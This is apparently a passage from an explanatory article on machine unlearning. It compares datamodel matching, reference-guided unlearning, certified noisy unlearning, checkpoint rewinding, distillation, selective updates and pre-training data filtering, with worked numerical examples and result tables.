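If fine-tuning fails because it lacks targets, good targets should make it work. It did work in oracle matching, which uses the retrained model's outputs as targets. A developer doesn't have those outputs, so Georgiev and colleagues tried predicting them.

### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Their method, datamodel matching, builds on data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's output on a given input. A datamodel for an input x has one coefficient for each training example. The sum of the coefficients over any subset of the examples predicts the output on x of a model trained on that subset. To find the coefficients, the researchers train many models on random halves of the data, record each model's output on x, and fit a linear regression that predicts this output based on the examples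 the model was trained on.

Deleting the forget set then means subtracting its coefficients from the current output:

estimated target for x = current output on x − (sum of the forgotten examples' coefficients for x)

Suppose someone withdraws two photos of the same dog. On the first photo, the right class has a logit of 4.6, which in the earlier example meant a probability of 0.99. Training on this photo contributed 1.5 to that logit, and training on the second contributed 0.9. The estimated target is therefore 4.6 − 2.4 = 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. Subtracting only the first photo's contribution would give 3.1, or 0.96, and leave the model too confident. If the model could predict an example without having seen it, the coefficients would be close to zero and the target close to the current output.

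A company could apply this formula to the model's outputs and leave the weights alone. Georgiev and colleagues found that the corrected outputs closely matched those of retrained models on almost all images. But the original weights would still exist, and every new input would need its own coefficients. Datamodel matching instead uses the corrected outputs as targets for fine-tuning. Like oracle matching, it fine-tunes the model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

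On CIFAR-10 and Living-17, the method's KLoM scores approached those of full retraining and were nearly as good as with the true outputs. Accuracy on retained and held-out images didn't suffer. The method also did much better than training from scratch on the retain set with the same compute. Approximate targets are therefore enough on these tasks, even for the forget sets of similar images on which ascent does much damage. As with oracle matching, some predictions still differed from those of fully retrained models, especially on retained images.

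### Paying for the predictions

That comparison includes only the fine-tuning. For their main results, Georgiev and colleagues first trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data. If each model took half the computation of a full training run, training them all took as much computation as 10,000 retrainings.

They reply that a developer needs to do this work only once for many requests, because the same coefficients work for new forget sets. They add that papers on unlearning usually leave such preparation out of their comparisons. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. Using more models kept improving predictions for random subsets of the data, but the benefit for unlearning began to level off.

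Suppose fine-tuning uses 5% as much compute as retraining, so each deletion saves 95%. With 20,000 models, the developer breaks even after about 10,500 separate deletions, and with 1,000 models after about 530. A company that handles requests in batches may never reach that many. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, and they warn that too many updates may change the model so much that the coefficients need recalibrating.

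A faster estimator called TRAK strengthens the reply. It approximates the coefficients from the gradients of trained models, with about a thousandth of the compute that the regression needs. By the same calculation, the developer would break even after about 11 deletions. Unlearning with TRAK was less accurate than with the regression, but still much better than gradient ascent, retain-set fine-tuning or SCRUB.

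As with oracle matching, many more classes would require much more compute, and a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every position in a text.

### Targets from held-out images

Reference-guided unlearning avoids the thousands of models by taking its targets from held-out data. Mirlach and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of forgotten images, and a minibatch of held-out images with the same number from each class.
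2. Run the original model on the held-out images and average its predicted probabilities.
3. Change the weights to move the prediction for every forgotten image towards that average, while training normally on retained images.

The only notable extra computation is running the frozen original model on the held-out images. The developer has to keep some labelled images out of training, but a few dozen were enough on CIFAR-10 and about 90 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

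The researchers measured each model's average distance from the retrained model across accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets and the result of a membership test. Their method had the smallest average distance in four of the six main comparisons with other methods and the second smallest in the other two. The table shows three of the six comparisons. A score of 50% on the membership test is equivalent to guessing.

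| Task | Model | Forgotten images correct | Test images correct | Membership test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forget 10% | Retrained | 94.3% | 93.8% | 50.2% |
| | Reference-guided | 96.7% | 90.6% | 51.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, forget 50% | Retrained | 48.3% | 48.0% | 50.3% |
| | Reference-guided | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, forget 1% | Retrained | 61.5% | 60.9% | 49.8% |
| | Reference-guided | 52.9% | 52.3% | 45.1% |

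The match is close when the method has to forget half of Tiny-ImageNet and poor when it has to forget only 1%. The method lowered test accuracy in all three cases.

The targets are also crude, because every image in a minibatch gets the same one. Suppose a minibatch contains equal numbers of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the model gives the correct class of a held-out image a probability of 90% on average, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Averaged over the minibatch, every class gets 10%, so that is the target for cats and dogs alike. The loss for random relabelling is lowest at the same prediction. Since the model still classified 96.7% of the forgotten images correctly, training must have ended far from that target, and the good results probably depend a lot on when training stops and on the training on retained images.

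This would explain why it hardly mattered in the experiments whether the reference predictions came from the original model or a retrained one, or whether the held-out images were from the same classes as the forgotten ones. But when the forget set was a whole class, which the original model still recognises, a retrained model gave better targets.

Reference-guided unlearning thus removes one fault of ascent, because its forgetting loss has a minimum. It doesn't supply a separate target for each example.

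### A certificate from added noise

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do without targets and aim for a proof. Their procedure uses only the retain set:

1. If the original weights, taken together as one long vector, exceed a set length, scale them down to it.
2. Take a number of noisy steps, each of the form below.
3. Finish with ordinary training.

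new weights = old weights − η × (gradient, cut to a maximum length + λ × old weights) + random noise

The argument for why this works compares a run of the procedure from the original model with a run from a retrained one. Step 1 limits how far apart the two runs start, and clipping the gradients limits how much further apart each step can push them. Weight decay (the λ term) pulls them together, and the noise masks the remaining difference. With enough noise and enough steps, the two results satisfy the (ε, δ) condition, whatever the shape of the loss. Ordinary training on the retain set can't undo this guarantee, because it doesn't use the forgotten data.

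The certificate therefore compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) describes this definition as weaker than requiring the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from one that was only retrained. Two models would easily satisfy it if the noise had made both useless.

Koloskova and colleagues made a network with only 20,000 weights forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. It reached 50% after 23 passes, while retraining took 30. The saving was smaller when they put a small network on top of a larger one already trained on public images. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 took 32 passes instead of 34.

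The noise is very large compared with the weights. In one run on the small network, step 1 limited the weight vector to a length of 20, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight. Over 20,000 weights, that adds a random vector of length 0.25 × √20,000, or about 35, at each of 30 steps. Weight decay also halved the old weights at each step, shrinking them to about a billionth of their original size by the end. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered within about one pass of ordinary training and overtook retraining.

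Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that the model had kept useful information. Dolgova and Stich (2026) argue against this interpretation in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The certificate holds for any two starting models within the length limit, including when one of them has random weights. If the procedure fails to reach a given accuracy in 10% of runs from the original model, then with ε = 1 it fails in at most about 27% of runs from random weights. The same steps would then train a model quickly from scratch, so the speed wouldn't depend on what the original model had learned. Dolgova and Stich conclude that a certificate of this kind, with the number of steps fixed in advance, can't both guarantee good accuracy and be faster than retraining.

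The noise also gets worse as models get larger, since its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied the procedure to a small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 steps of ordinary training.

One proposed change divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. Each weight in the active block gets as much noise as before, but with ten blocks, the noise vector in one step is about a third as long. The other change replaces the worst-case distance between the two starting models with a measured one. In a test that removed one CIFAR-10 class, the resulting model had a test accuracy of 83.4% and took 0.85 minutes to produce, compared with 86.1% and 46 minutes for retraining.

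The 0.85 minutes do not include the measurement, for which the researchers trained ten pairs of models, one model in each pair with some of the data and the other without it. The guarantee holds only if the distance for the actual request is no larger than the estimate, and a very different kind of request needs new measurements. Dolgova and Stich's certificate, like datamodel matching, therefore makes sense only when the same preparation can be used for many similar deletions.

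### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Fine-tuning on the retain set often stalls. The two-weight model, for example, stayed at (2, 3), when retraining would have given (2, 0). If the developer had saved a copy halfway through training, at (1, 1.5), fine-tuning that copy on the retained example alone would have ended at (2, 1.5), with half of the unwanted weight gone.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) turns this into a method with a guarantee. The developer saves a checkpoint when K of the T training steps remain. After a deletion request, the developer loads the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds noise to the weights once. The developer also adds noise to the original model before releasing it. Each checkpoint requires storing only one extra copy of the weights. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can calculate it by solving for the weights at each earlier step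 in turn, if training used plain gradient descent with small enough steps.

The proof follows two training runs, one with the forget set and one without. They start from the same weights and drift apart, so an earlier checkpoint is closer to the run that never used the data. For a small forget set, the noise required is roughly proportional to

(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K

where η is the learning rate and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. Take ηL = 0.01 and T = 1,000. Rewinding through half of the training lowers the required noise by less than 1%, and rewinding through 90% lowers it by 37%. To remove nine tenths of the noise, the developer has to go back about 99% of the way, which is almost the same as retraining.

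Koloskova and colleagues criticise the method because of this exponential growth and because L is hard to determine for a modern network. The version for ordinary minibatch training, in *Descend or Rewind?*, requires even more noise. Its proof limits only the average distance between the runs, so for δ = 10⁻⁵ it needs 100,000 times as much noise as it would if the same limit held in every run.

In practice, rewinding works better than these formulas guarantee. Mu and Klabjan trained a network to label celebrities' photos as male or female, then removed all photos of some celebrities, which is closer to a real deletion request than removing a random forget set. The table gives the AUC for the labels and for a membership test, where random guessing would score 0.5.

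| Model | Labels, forgotten people | Labels, test photos | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.497 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.601 |
| SCRUB | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.618 |
| Rewound 7–10% | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.563 |
| Rewound 74% | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.533 |

Fine-tuning and SCRUB left the network performing far too well on the forgotten people. Rewinding lowered its performance on their photos too far, although Mu and Klabjan count the larger drop as a success. It also lowered the score on the test photos by three or four points. The rewound models in the table have a small, fixed amount of noise instead of the amount the formula prescribes, so these figures don't show how accurate the network would be with a useful guarantee.

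Mu and Klabjan later compared rewinding with plain fine-tuning without noise. On the celebrity photos, plain fine-tuning barely moved the weights, as expected from the stalling account, and rewinding hardly changed the distance from the retrained weights. On hospital records, plain fine-tuning moved the weights away from both the original and the retrained model, while rewinding moved them towards the retrained one. Rewinding fixes the stall, but the developer still has to choose how far to go back, and a longer rewind takes more computation.

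### Making the result last

Matching outputs can leave knowledge in the weights, as Lee and colleagues found with the bilingual model that relearned Korean quickly. A network that learned the same outputs from random weights had no such head start, and they turned this difference into a method:

1. Apply any unlearning method that stops the model from showing the unwanted knowledge.
2. Make a student by shrinking the unlearned model's weights and adding random noise to them.
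3. Train the student to copy the unlearned model's outputs.

The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that those outputs never show. Adding a little noise lets the student recover quickly but may leave some of the old knowledge in place, while adding a lot means it has to relearn nearly everything. On the language and arithmetic tasks tested, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining.

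That saves compute, but distillation still takes far more than a short fine-tuning run. It also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if ascent has overshot on a forgotten example, the student learns the overshot output. Distillation addresses suppression but does not supply the missing targets.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, Sondej and Yang (2025) try to make unlearning last after a short run by making the updates more selective. A gradient step changes a layer according to the activations entering it and the gradients coming back. Both consist largely of features common to many texts, such as grammar or the general subject. Suppose a layer receives the activations (10, 1) for a fact the model should forget, where the first number is common to thousands of sentences and the second is specific to the fact. An ordinary ascent step changes the weight on the first number ten times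 as much as the weight on the second. Most of the step therefore disrupts how the model processes unrelated text, and later training on almost anything can reverse it.

Sondej and Yang find the most common directions in the activations and gradients and remove them before calculating each update. In the example, (10, 1) becomes (0, 1). On WMDP questions with Llama-3.1-8B, they report that their method reduced accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best earlier method did for biology, and 30 times as much for cybersecurity, while raising the loss on ordinary text by only about 0.1%. These ratios are so large partly because the earlier method achieved little. Still, the result supports the overlap diagnosis, because removing what the texts share reduced the damage and made the forgetting last longer. The method doesn't set a target loss, so it is better suited to removing knowledge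 than to deleting someone's data.

### Planning for deletion before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out text related to hazardous biology, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

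The filtered models kept their low scores on biology questions through 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't raise their scores either, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models. Knowledge that has been removed should be this hard to bring back. The filtered models also can't overshoot by forgetting too much, because they were trained without the filtered material and so already are the retrained models that unlearning is meant to match.

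But the filter has to identify text on the subject, and leaving out one document in twelve also removes harmless text. A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. Filtering also doesn't help a person who asks for deletion after training.

Removable modules, as in GRAM (2026), offer more flexibility. Training directs what the network learns from chosen data into a separate module, which the developer can later remove. Deletion then needs no gradient ascent, and the developer can keep the module in a version for trusted users. The deletion is only as complete as the separation, because anything the rest of the network has learned about the subject remains. The developer must also decide before training which data belong together, which is feasible for a field such as virology but much harder for millions of individual users, any of whom may later ask for deletion.
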